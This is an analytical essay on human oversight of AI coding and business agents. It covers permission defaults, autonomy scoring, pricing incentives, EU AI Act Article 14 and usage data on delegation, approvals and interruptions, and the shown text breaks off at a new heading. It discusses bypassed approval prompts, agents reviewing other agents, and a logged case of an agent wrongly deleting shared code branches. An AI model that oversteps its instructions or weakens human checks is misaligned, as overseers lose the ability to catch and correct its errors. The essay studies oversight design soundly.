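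Such comparisons go out of date quickly. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* that by August OpenAI had removed or retired two options that appeared in its June documentation. One was a shortcut for running with few interruptions, and the other required user approval for everything except commands recognized as safe.

### Scoring autonomy from an agent's code

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon et al., 2025) proposes inspecting an agent's *orchestration code* rather than manuals, which describe what a developer says a product does. Orchestration code is the software around the model that gives it tools, passes it results and determines when it stops. An assessor scores the code on the impact the agent can have and the oversight it is under. The assessor doesn't have to run the agent, which saves money and avoids the risk that it does something harmful during the test.

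An assessor inspecting the agent at the imaginary claims desk would score its impact higher if she found a function for paying claimants than if it could only read files. She would then look for the code that makes it wait for a clerk. Cihon and colleagues demonstrated the method on AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building agents, and on selected applications. In an early version of AutoGen, one parameter determined whether the software requested human input at every turn, only when a run was about to end, or never, so an assessor could read that part of the design from the code.

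The method works less well when the decision depends on something other than the code. In Codex, a setting determines whether an approval request goes to the user or to the reviewer agent, so an assessor who counted approval steps would give both arrangements the same score. Claude Code's starting mode depends on the version, the user's settings and the employer's rules, and Anthropic can switch auto mode off from its own servers. The code also doesn't show how the model will behave. Two models running on identical code may differ in how often they ask for help, and a clerk may not read what they send her.

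Lack of access is another obstacle. OpenAI publishes Codex's code, including the default policy for its reviewer agent, but outsiders can't inspect most commercial agents this way. A regulator could demand access, or a large customer could require it by contract.

### What the price rewards

A vendor that charges per user loses revenue when a client cuts staff. GitHub introduced the business version of Copilot at $19 per user a month, a price that suits a tool for people who still do the work. In 2023, Intercom instead charged clients $0.99 for each case resolved by Fin, its AI customer-service agent. A case counted as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for more.

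Suppose a copilot-style tool at the claims desk costs $50 per clerk a month. The vendor would earn $6,000 a year from ten clerks, but only $1,200 if the desk were cut to two. An agent priced at $0.99 for each of the 950 claims it settles a week would bring in about $49,000 a year. If its designers made it cautious enough to pass another 100 ordinary claims a week to the clerks, the vendor would lose about $5,100 a year. Charging per resolved case directly rewards a vendor for settling cases without human involvement.

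The insurer's own incentive is larger under either pricing model, because those 100 extra claims would occupy one more clerk, at $60,000 a year. The pricing model mostly determines whether the vendor also benefits if the insurer does without that clerk.

A vendor that charges by result earns nothing from a failed case, so it has a reason to prevent failures. How much this helps oversight depends on who decides what counts as success. If silence counts as a resolution, the vendor gets paid when a claimant gives up after a wrongful refusal, just as it does when a claimant is satisfied. An insurer could instead withhold the vendor's payment for any claim that the insurer's auditor later reopened. The vendor would then gain from accuracy, though it would have no reason to make the auditor's job easier.

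Other prices fall in between. Salesforce launched its Agentforce agents in 2024 at $2 per conversation, whether or not the agent finished the case, and in 2025 added a price of $0.10 per action. Per-action pricing gives the vendor a reason to keep agents acting rather than waiting for a person.

Automated checks can also add to what customers pay for computing. In August Anthropic stopped charging for the classifier's work on its subscription plans. Separate classifier requests still count toward the bill on enterprise plans and accounts that pay by usage, although Anthropic has been moving the review into the model requests, which removes the extra calls. OpenAI says automatic review can add to a customer's Codex usage. Prompting a human adds nothing to the vendor's bill, but the employer pays for that person's time.

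### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that regulate this part of product design. Article 14 applies to *high-risk* systems, such as those used to select job applicants or judge creditworthiness. It divides responsibility for human oversight between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build the necessary measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. They have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

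- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- intervene, or bring the system safely to a halt.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. Codex leaves its event logs off by default, which would be a poor starting point for a high-risk use.

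Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other uses, a well-designed audit and a working stop control could be enough for a provider to comply. An automated reviewer could support human oversight but not replace it, because the Act requires oversight by natural persons.

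The Act applies this principle only to a list of uses. The list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not ordinary programming or the handling of car-repair claims, so the imaginary claims desk would probably fall outside it. A firm that uses a general-purpose agent for a high-risk purpose can take on the duties of a provider, which gives it a reason to care which controls the original developer included.

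These duties were to apply from August 2026 for most listed uses. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the start date to December 2, 2027 for listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys. Under that timetable, developers can set defaults for another year before Article 14 constrains any of them.

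### Microsoft's draft code

A developer can also commit to human control without a law requiring it. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and completing the task. It requires a model to let people shut it down, and to leave a job unfinished if the only way to finish it is to get around a rule.

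Those priorities are clear, and they conflict with charging only for finished cases. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it published it, so the draft does not yet describe any product. Microsoft intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code also governs how a model responds to control. Even a model that always accepts a stop order is little help if nobody is watching, and defaults, prompts and logs determine whether anyone is in a position to exercise control.

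### The same checkpoint in use

Product documents list two similar approval checkpoints in Claude Code, one where the user approves a plan before the agent starts to edit and one where she approves a single action. Anthropic's August figures show that users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for individual actions. Someone inspecting only the product would have counted each checkpoint equally, as one opportunity to refuse.

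Inspecting a product's defaults also does not show how many people keep them. Before auto mode became the default, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already started with permission prompts bypassed, so the manual's description of a product that asked for permission before acting was wrong for those sessions.

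## Usage records: the same task in a chat product and in an agent

Usage records show what users hand over to an AI product within the limits of its settings. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, allows a fairly close comparison between a chat product and an agent because Anthropic runs both on the same family of models.

### How the index classifies a conversation

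Each edition of the index begins with a random sample. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) drew one million conversations from Claude's chat product in a single week of November 2025. A Claude model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, and Anthropic's researchers work with the totals rather than the text. The model matches the conversation to a task in O*NET, a US catalogue of what each occupation involves, and assigns it to one of five patterns:

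| Pattern | What the user does | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task with little back-and-forth | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and supplies feedback as needed | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works through the task with Claude | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for comments on her own work | Augmentation |

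About 3% of conversations fit none of these. The two categories are sometimes hard to tell apart. For example, if a user asks for an edit to an email and then asks to make it more casual, Anthropic classes the conversation as a feedback loop, though it could easily be classed as task iteration.

Since January the index has also scored *AI autonomy*, the amount of decision-making that the user leaves to Claude, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). An automated task can still score low on autonomy. For example, a user who asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French has automated the task but left Claude little to decide. A clerk who asks whether a policy covers a damaged door leaves Claude much more to decide. Autonomy is the more useful measure for oversight because it tracks how many choices the AI makes that a person would otherwise have made.

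Anthropic checked the classifier against a human researcher on a small set of conversations that users had submitted with feedback, and vouches only for the direction of the results, not their exact values. Averaging over many conversations reduces random errors but would not remove a consistent bias. If the classifier gave higher autonomy scores to transcripts full of commands and file edits, an agent would seem to have more autonomy even when its user had not delegated more to it.

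### Claude Code compared with chat and Cowork

For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic sorted conversations by what Claude produced, such as a translation, a website or a blog post. Autonomy was higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork for 26 of the 31 kinds of output. The average gap across all conversations was 0.37 points, equivalent to 37 of every 100 conversations moving up one level on the scale. For scripts and code snippets, the gap was 0.53 points.

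People bring different work to the two products. In either product, building an app leaves more to decide than doing a calculation does. Anthropic attributes about a third of the 0.37-point gap to these differences in work and the rest, about 0.25 points, to people delegating more when they do the same tasks in Claude Code.

Blog posts and articles are the clearest case, since users ask for much the same thing in each product. The median conversation that produces one in chat or Cowork has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session has a single human prompt. A chat user can change the argument or correct a fact after each answer, but a Claude Code user usually gives no further direction before the post is finished. She can still reject the post, and her prompt may include a detailed outline, so the number of prompts doesn't measure how much thought she put in. But she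 has fewer chances to notice problems early.

Anthropic's comparison group combines chat with Cowork, an agent that can work for hours without its user. If people delegate in Cowork much as they do in Claude Code, the published figures understate the gap between an ordinary chat product and an agent.

### Product, model or user

More capable models could explain the gap, since Opus, Anthropic's stronger class of model, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Anthropic repeated the comparison using only conversations with Sonnet, a less capable class. A smaller gap of 0.26 points remained, and Anthropic concluded that the product is "likely more important than the underlying model".

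The Sonnet comparison is good evidence that stronger models don't explain the whole gap. It is weaker evidence that the product explains the rest, because the remaining 0.26 points also reflect who the users are and what they are making. If differences in output account for a third of this gap too, only about 0.17 points remain for the same work on the same class of model. Restricting the comparison to Sonnet may also tilt it toward simpler work, since Anthropic found in the March 2026 edition that paying chat users chose Opus for 55% of coding and mathematical tasks but 45% of educational ones.

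Differences in who uses each product could produce the whole gap, even if neither product changes anyone's behaviour. Suppose that, in both products, users who like to hand work over score 3.8 and users who like to stay involved score 3.2. If the first group accounts for 80% of Claude Code sessions and 20% of chat conversations, the averages are 3.68 and 3.32. That is a gap of 0.36 points, almost what Anthropic measured. Comparing only Sonnet conversations would not remove this gap.

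People do seem to differ in this way. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, assigned 73 students in rotation to three versions of the same website. The first had only the ordinary menus, the second added an AI assistant, and the third had both but told students to rely on the assistant as much as possible. Everyone did the same 16 tasks, such as creating a post or deleting a user. Differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used the assistant, far more than differences between tasks did. The students showed no clear tendency to keep risky operations, such as deletions, for themselves. This was a small study of artificial tasks that used the number of chat messages as a proxy for delegation, but it makes selection hard to dismiss. Anthropic's own user survey also suggests selection, since women used Claude Code less and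 automated less than men in similar occupations.

Selection by experience could have the opposite effect. In the March edition, people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to iterate and less likely to give directive requests. If Claude Code attracts experienced users, their habits would narrow the gap between the two products. But people who want to hand over a whole job have an obvious reason to use the agent, so selection probably makes the product's effect look larger than it is.

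Still, the product seems very likely to have some effect. A chat product normally waits for the user after each answer, whereas an agent carries on to the next step, so a person who does nothing will delegate more to the agent. We can't tell from Anthropic's figures whether this accounts for most of the 0.25 points or only a small part.

### What a randomised or staggered rollout would add

Anthropic could measure the agent's effect on autonomy by choosing 10,000 chat users at random, offering the agent to a random half, and scoring everything both halves do over the next month. Each half would contain about the same mix of eager and reluctant delegators. Suppose 30% of the people offered the agent start using it, and the average autonomy score for everyone offered it is 0.06 higher than the other half's. If the offer changed nothing for those who ignored it, the average effect on those who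 took it up is 0.06 / 0.3, or 0.2 points. Because the comparison includes people who declined the offer, it wouldn't mistake users' existing preference for delegating for an effect of the agent.

A staggered rollout is easier for a firm to arrange. The imaginary insurer could give the agent to one claims office in March, another in May and a third in July, and compare each office's change with the change in offices that don't have it yet. Lasting differences between the offices and a model upgrade that reached all of them at once would cancel out. The comparison would fail if the most eager office went first because it was about to delegate more anyway, which is a reason to choose the order at random.

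Random assignment has limits because participants may not follow the instructions. METR (2026), a research organisation that studies how AI affects software developers' productivity, reported selection problems in its experiments. It suggested that shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, would improve compliance.

Cursor, an AI programming tool, provides the closest thing to a test of a default. It released its agent in November 2024 and later made it the default way to generate code. Suproteem Sarkar, of the University of Chicago, compared 24 organisations that had access to Cursor with eight that did not. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that weekly merged code changes rose by 39% after the default changed. Schulz's *The productivity impact of coding agents*, published by Cursor, adds that experienced developers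 wrote more plans before coding. The comparison controls for general trends in software work, but eight organisations is a small comparison group, and any better model that reached Cursor's customers at the same time would look like an effect of the default. Merged code also measures output, which can rise because people delegate more or because they work faster.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compares those who adopted a tool with similar developers. Autocomplete raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative increase reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents, but it was only 50% when the researchers counted projects rather than coding activity. MIT Sloan attributes the smaller increase to the people who still have to review changes and launch the software. By design, the study's autonomous agents could not release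 software directly, which left a human checkpoint near the end of the work, as in GitHub's coding agent.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study that compared two products from Perplexity, an AI search company, on matched tasks. The company's agent, Computer, did substantially more of the work than its Search product, finished sooner and led users to attempt a wider range of tasks. This agrees with Anthropic's finding. Matching tasks doesn't control for differences between users, however, so the comparison leaves open the same question about who chose the agent.

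### Chat use moved back toward augmentation

If better models or growing confidence always led to more delegation, automation in Claude's chat product should have kept rising. It rose for most of 2025 and then fell:

| Chat conversations | Directive | All automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |

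Automation first exceeded augmentation in the August data, which Appel and colleagues published in September. The January 2026 edition reported that augmentation was ahead again, and it rose slightly more in the February data, which Anthropic published in March.

Anthropic suggests that new features may have caused the return to augmentation. Between August and November it added file creation, memory that lasts between conversations, and Skills, which let users customise workflows. A user who receives a spreadsheet inside the chat can ask for another column or a different chart. Consistent with this, most of the growth in augmentation came from task iteration rather than requests for explanations. If Anthropic is right, a developer can make its product more capable while involving users more in the work.

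But the timing is the only evidence that features caused the change, and other explanations fit it too. One is a change in measurement, because Anthropic classified the November conversations with a newer Claude model than it had used for August. When Appel and colleagues reclassified the August data with an older model, they got an automation share of 45% instead of 49%, a difference as large as the whole fall between August and November. Anthropic says that changing the classifier usually has modest effects, but a modest effect would be enough to produce the fall in automation. The seven-point fall in directive use is harder to explain this way.

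Another explanation is that people who wanted to delegate coding left the chat product for Claude Code. Anthropic reports such a migration in its March edition, but this can explain only part of the change by November. The share of chat conversations about coding and mathematics fell from about 36% to 34%, roughly what would happen if three of every 100 conversations, all about coding, had moved elsewhere. Even if all three had been automation, their departure would have lowered the automation share only from 49% to about 47%. Augmentation also grew across a wide range of occupations, which the departure of programmers would not explain.

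Product features have a clearer effect on which tasks people use a product for. Searching electronic sources rose from 0.03% of chat use in early 2025 to 0.49% in August, after Anthropic released web search in March. Internet and library research rose from 0.003% to 0.27% after it released a research mode in April. These large relative increases in tasks the features made possible show that people use a new capability when a product offers it, but not whether they then check the work less.

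Appel and colleagues found that people in countries with low use of Claude per head delegated more than people in high-use countries, even after accounting for differences in their tasks. The chat product's design is much the same everywhere, so income, culture or the kind of person who adopts AI early must explain some of the variation.

### Why business records look so automated

Businesses can also use Claude through its *API*, which lets their own software send requests to the model. In August 2025, Appel and colleagues classified 77% of API records as automation and 12% as augmentation, while chat conversations split almost evenly between the two. Differences in the work can't explain this gap, since automation was the more common category for 97% of tasks in the API data and 47% in chat.

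The way Anthropic records API traffic explains at least some of it. Each record contains one request and one response, with no link to earlier requests. If an employee uses her company's own chat program to revise a letter six times, Anthropic may receive six separate records, and a classifier designed to detect back-and-forth will find little in any of them.

The records also leave out any later review in the customer's own systems. If the imaginary insurer's software sends Claude a claim file and requests a decision, Anthropic's record is the same whether a clerk then decides for herself or the software pays the claimant. The classifier would count both cases as automation. Appel and colleagues write that API output flows directly to users or other systems. That may well be typical, but it can't be confirmed from the records.

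A high automation share doesn't mean that businesses leave more decisions to the model. In the November data, about three quarters of API records showed automation, yet chat users gave Claude more autonomy on average. Much business use consists of narrow jobs such as sorting emails into set categories, where the model does all the work but has little to decide. Claude also judged that it had succeeded in 49% of API records, compared with 67% of chat conversations. This gap may arise partly because chat users can correct Claude as they go, and partly because API records contain so little of each exchange.

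Changes over time are also hard to interpret. API automation fell sharply by February 2026, while Claude Code came to account for a large share of the sampled traffic. Claude Code breaks one programming job into many small calls, and the index labels each as a separate task. The fall could mean that businesses were working more collaboratively with Claude, or only that the sample contained more fragments of Claude Code sessions. Measuring how much businesses delegate would require following whole jobs from the first request to what was finally done with the result.

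*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) proposes looking instead at the files people write to configure agents, which state a goal, a procedure and the tools to use. A configuration file on GitHub is evidence that someone meant to hand over a recurring task, whereas a chat log often leaves unclear whether the user wanted the task done or only wanted help with it. But the file doesn't show how often the agent ran or whether anyone read its output.

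### OpenAI's records

In the week before June 11, 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns used at least one outside tool, compared with 21.9% of ChatGPT turns, according to Johnston and colleagues, who include OpenAI staff and paid contractors. They found that people mostly ask Codex to produce or change something, whereas earlier research on conversational AI found that nearly half of all prompts were requests for information or advice. The difference is in the same direction as Anthropic's, but Johnston and colleagues did not publish a gap for the same task on the same model, so their figures can't confirm the size of Anthropic's gap.

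The usage records show that agent use depends heavily on the user's surroundings. Codex produced 16.5% of the two products' output for individual customers, 63.3% for organisations and 99.8% for OpenAI's own workers, measured in tokens (the small units of text that models process). If capability alone determined who uses agents, these shares should be much closer. They exaggerate how many people had switched, because a few heavy users can generate most of the text. Fewer than 1% of active individual users and 17.3% of organisational users had opened Codex in the previous 28 days.

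Adoption inside OpenAI suggests that employers also influence how much staff use agents. Its legal and recruiting staff barely used Codex in January 2026. By early April Codex produced about 20% of their AI output, and within another month about 75%. During this period OpenAI was running training sessions and encouraging every department to adopt the agent, while also improving the product. Other companies may be beginning a similar shift. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports that weekly Codex users in corporate legal departments had increased 108-fold since February, compared with fivefold in engineering. Legal use started from a very small base, however, and in June Codex still produced only 1.9% of the average legal user's output in the organisations that Johnston and colleagues studied.

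Users also began giving Codex larger tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users sent at least one request that a model estimated would take an experienced person eight hours or more. In May 2026, 25.6% did. Codex had gained better models and many new users in the meantime, and people who send more requests are more likely to include a large one, so product design alone can't explain the rise. For oversight, larger requests mean that more work can accumulate before the user sees a result.

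Some users also divide their attention among several agents. In one week in June, 28.6% of OpenAI's workers ran five or more Codex agents simultaneously at least once, while about two thirds of outside users never ran more than one at a time. A person running five agents for an hour can watch each one for at most 12 minutes on average.

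## Usage records: what happens to approvals and interruptions

A person who stops approving an agent's actions may or may not still be watching it. In February 2026 Anthropic tried to find out which, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, using two sets of records. The Claude Code records cover whole sessions, including how long the agent ran and when somebody stopped it. The API records cover agents that thousands of customers built, but only as separate *tool calls*, which are single actions such as running a command, opening a file or sending a message.

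### Approvals fall and interruptions rise

People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A *turn* lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

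Approval of each action was the default at the time, so everyone using full auto-approve had chosen it. This counts against the simplest version of the claim that product design steers users away from oversight, because the heaviest users moved away from human approval despite the default. The default still seems to have mattered, since most newcomers' sessions kept at least some approvals. But the frequent prompts also gave people a reason to switch, since they prevented users from starting a large task and walking away, as Anthropic acknowledged when it launched auto mode.

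Individuals may have changed less than these averages suggest. The auto-approve figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out had averaged about five a day. Suppose heavy users auto-approve 40% of their sessions from the first day, everyone else auto-approves 15%, and heavy users account for a fifth of newcomers' sessions. The newcomers' average is then 20%. If only heavy users reach 750 sessions, the average there is 40%, even though nobody's habits have changed. Anthropic prefers to explain the rise as a steady growth of trust, which is plausible, but much of it could come from lighter users dropping out of the average at higher session counts.

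Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of strategy. Newcomers can refuse an action at the prompt, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. But the averages don't establish that the same people do both. Suppose 40% of experienced users' sessions run on full auto-approve with no interruptions, while users interrupt 15% of turns in the other 60%. If the sessions are equally long, the overall interruption rate is still 9%, even though nobody steps in where the prompts are off. This case is extreme and probably not the true one. Anthropic itself raises a milder possibility, that experienced users interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

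People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with catching mistakes. A Claude model sorted 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason, and these were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
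| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% | To change what they had asked for | 5% |

If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons as everyone else, they supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns. Someone who interrupts because the agent is slow is looking at the screen but hasn't necessarily judged the work.

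Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. So as approval prompts disappear, the model increasingly determines when people are consulted. Anthropic treats these pauses as a form of oversight but warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

### How long people let the agent run

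The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest turns got longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

The increase was smooth, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic infers that model capability was not the only cause and that the models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. This inference is reasonable but not strong, because users may need weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would smooth out any jump. The mix of users was also changing. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter over roughly the same period.

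Records from Anthropic's own staff fit the capability explanation better. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People would intervene less if there was less to correct or if they had stopped checking, but less checking would not explain why the success rate, as judged by a Claude model, rose.

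### People in a million tool calls

A Claude model examined 998,481 API tool calls and the context around each. It classified 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be in the loop in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as emailing a customer, looked irreversible.

The 73% is an upper limit on how many calls had a person visibly involved. When Anthropic checked Claude's labels, Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no person involved, but it sometimes labeled a call as involving a person when none was. For instance, a transcript may contain a human's message only because the agent is moderating it. At least a quarter of the calls therefore ran with no visible human involvement, though somebody may have reviewed the work later. A person can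 also be involved in a conversation without examining the particular action.

People were visibly involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who allow agents more freedom. It can't test the second explanation on the API because it doesn't know how experienced those users are.

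Anthropic concludes from this evidence that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and it advises governments not to require approval of every action. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells the agents, but there are good arguments for it. Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which suggests that many of the approvals that disappeared were worth little. Only a small share of actions were irreversible, so a person can undo most mistakes later.

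But people can only undo mistakes they discover. An insurer won't reopen a wrongly refused claim if nobody knows about the refusal. The 0.8% also amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample. The headline figures don't include how many of those calls had a person involved, which matters more for oversight than either average.

To be in a position to intervene, a person must also be watching and able to recognise a problem in time to act. The records contain some evidence of people doing this, but they can't establish how many of the unapproved actions anyone looked at. Involvement is lowest on the complex tasks, which is a bad sign because mistakes are presumably hardest to spot there. I accept Anthropic's standard for oversight, but I'm not convinced that its users generally meet it.

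Software may also make the standard look better than it is. It accounts for nearly half of the tool calls, and because the sample counts calls rather than agents, products that take many small steps carry more weight. Programmers can run tests on an agent's output before they release it, but no such test catches an agent that misreads an exclusion clause in an insurance claim. Anthropic expects the move from approving to monitoring to be slower, or to take another form, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

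Anthropic also scored groups of similar calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Few groups scored high on both. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk but 3.2 for autonomy, while automated cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated, and 2.2 would be a surprisingly low risk score for trading with real money.

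### People plan, the agent executes

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) separates planning decisions from execution decisions, which a count of approvals treats alike. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to Claude or to the user. *Planning* decisions concern what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. *Execution* decisions include which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

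On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Each prompt led to around ten actions by Claude, and a typical session had about four exchanges. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. When users delegated more of the planning, they thus had fewer occasions to check the result.

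This is the best evidence that human control moves to an earlier point in the work instead of vanishing. But an execution decision can do serious damage. The agent in Anthropic's incident log that deleted shared branches of code was following a person's instruction, but it carried the instruction out wrongly. At the imaginary claims desk, a manager tells the agent to settle ordinary claims under the current policy wording and refer the doubtful ones. She has made nearly all the planning decisions, but the agent still decides 950 claims a week.

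Users with more expertise let Claude do more between prompts. Novice sessions averaged about five actions and 600 words of output per prompt, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for expert sessions. Experts also got better results. The model classified 15% of novice sessions as successes backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions at intermediate level and above. When sessions ran into trouble, 15% of expert sessions and 4% of novice sessions still met that standard.

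These results support Anthropic's view of oversight, because the people who check in least often seem to be best able to notice and fix a problem. However, Anthropic's classifier rated users' expertise from the same transcripts that supplied the evidence of success. The ratings depended on how precisely users gave directions and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them, so a smooth session could make its user look more expert. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, in which Claude Code runs without a person at the keyboard. Anthropic calls this a substantial share of activity, and including it would probably lower people's share of all decisions.

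### When people are the bottleneck

Anthropic's own employees have gone further in this direction than most. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Respondents preferred to delegate tasks whose results they could easily check, and mostly kept design decisions for themselves. Even so, the number of actions Claude Code completed before it needed human input had risen from about 10 to about 20 in six months.

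*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, a year after that survey, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to one, according to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). The count covers only sessions that employees started themselves. It includes the hours of every *subagent* a session launches, so ten subagents working for an hour count as ten hours, and it assumes that every employee works 40 hours a week.

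At 19 to one, an employee who did nothing but supervise would have about three minutes for each hour of agent work. Many teams can't oversee their agents by reading everything they produce. Wilmers and colleagues converted the agents' output into words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026) highlights the results in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*: a week's output would take 12 hours to read in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, far more than the 168 hours in a week. Much of that output is presumably not worth reading, so these figures don't measure how much oversight is missing.

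*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports from the study that agents nevertheless spent about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions waiting for human input. The requests are also hard to sort by urgency. One engineer complained that an agent asking for the equivalent of help with a juice box sounds as urgent as one asking for help with a bleeding finger.

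That waiting creates pressure to remove checkpoints, and better models increase it. Suppose a job takes ten hours, of which the agent works for two and waits for a person for eight. An agent twice as fast would finish the job in nine hours, while halving the waits would cut it to six. With the faster agent, waiting would also rise from 80% to 89% of the total, making the checkpoints look more wasteful. Even a manager who values oversight might then want to remove them to save time, and a product that offers auto-approve lets her do so with one setting.

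The pressure has limits. Approval prompts account for only part of the waiting, since agents also wait for a person to give them a new task when they finish one. Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A firm pays no salary to an idle agent, and it loses little if the agent waits an hour while someone reads its work properly, unless a customer or competitor is pushing the firm to move faster. Speed evidently matters at Anthropic, where one employee told the researchers of an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything.

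### From checking the work to managing the checkers

Employees responded partly by building systems to watch the agents for them. Wilmers and colleagues call this *meta-work*, and its share of employees' interactive Claude sessions rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The model that classified the chats from one-line summaries also counted writing reusable instructions for Claude, planning for other agents and documenting working methods as meta-work. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study from 华尔街见闻, attributes most of the growth to managing agents, which includes monitoring them, writing specifications for groups of them and arranging for them to review one another.

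Some human checkpoints have therefore shifted from checking individual actions to maintaining the tools that monitor them. An engineer who once read each change may now maintain a dashboard, or an agent that decides which other agents' requests she should see. She can cover far more work this way, but she sees only what the dashboard or the triage agent shows her.

*My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes an extreme case of this arrangement, in which Claude Code agents built 11 features for the developer's iPhone app in a single night, over 14.6 hours. For each feature, one agent wrote a plan and a second, acting as manager, approved it. Two more agents, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, reviewed the finished code before the manager merged it. The process had every checkpoint a careful software team would want, but agents handled all of them,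 including plan approval, where users of Claude Code refuse far more often than they do for single actions. Even with no people to wait for, the models worked for only 26% of the night. The rest went on things such as tests, builds and waiting for messages from other agents.

Evidence from Anthropic's code is somewhat reassuring about looser checking. Wilmers and colleagues compared each person's agent-written and hand-written code from the same month and the same part of the codebase. They found no significant difference in how much of it engineers deleted or reversed within 90 days. This accounts well for differences between people, but employees still chose which jobs to give the agent. The deletion rate also reflects only the faults that somebody found, so if fewer people read the code, the rate can stay flat while quality falls.

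Other firms may not follow the same path, because Anthropic is only one company, sells the product it was studying, and tripled its staff in a year. It has started to publish measures of how well it oversees its internal agents, and says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outside evaluators will monitor such figures from within the company.

The shift also affects who will be able to do the checking later. Between early 2025 and 2026, the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, while hiring managers put more weight on judgement and autonomy. Hochstein objects that senior engineers have to start as junior ones. A firm that keeps experienced people to supervise its agents but stops hiring beginners can have good oversight for several years before it runs short of supervisors.

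## Experiments and field studies: how design affects the quality of oversight

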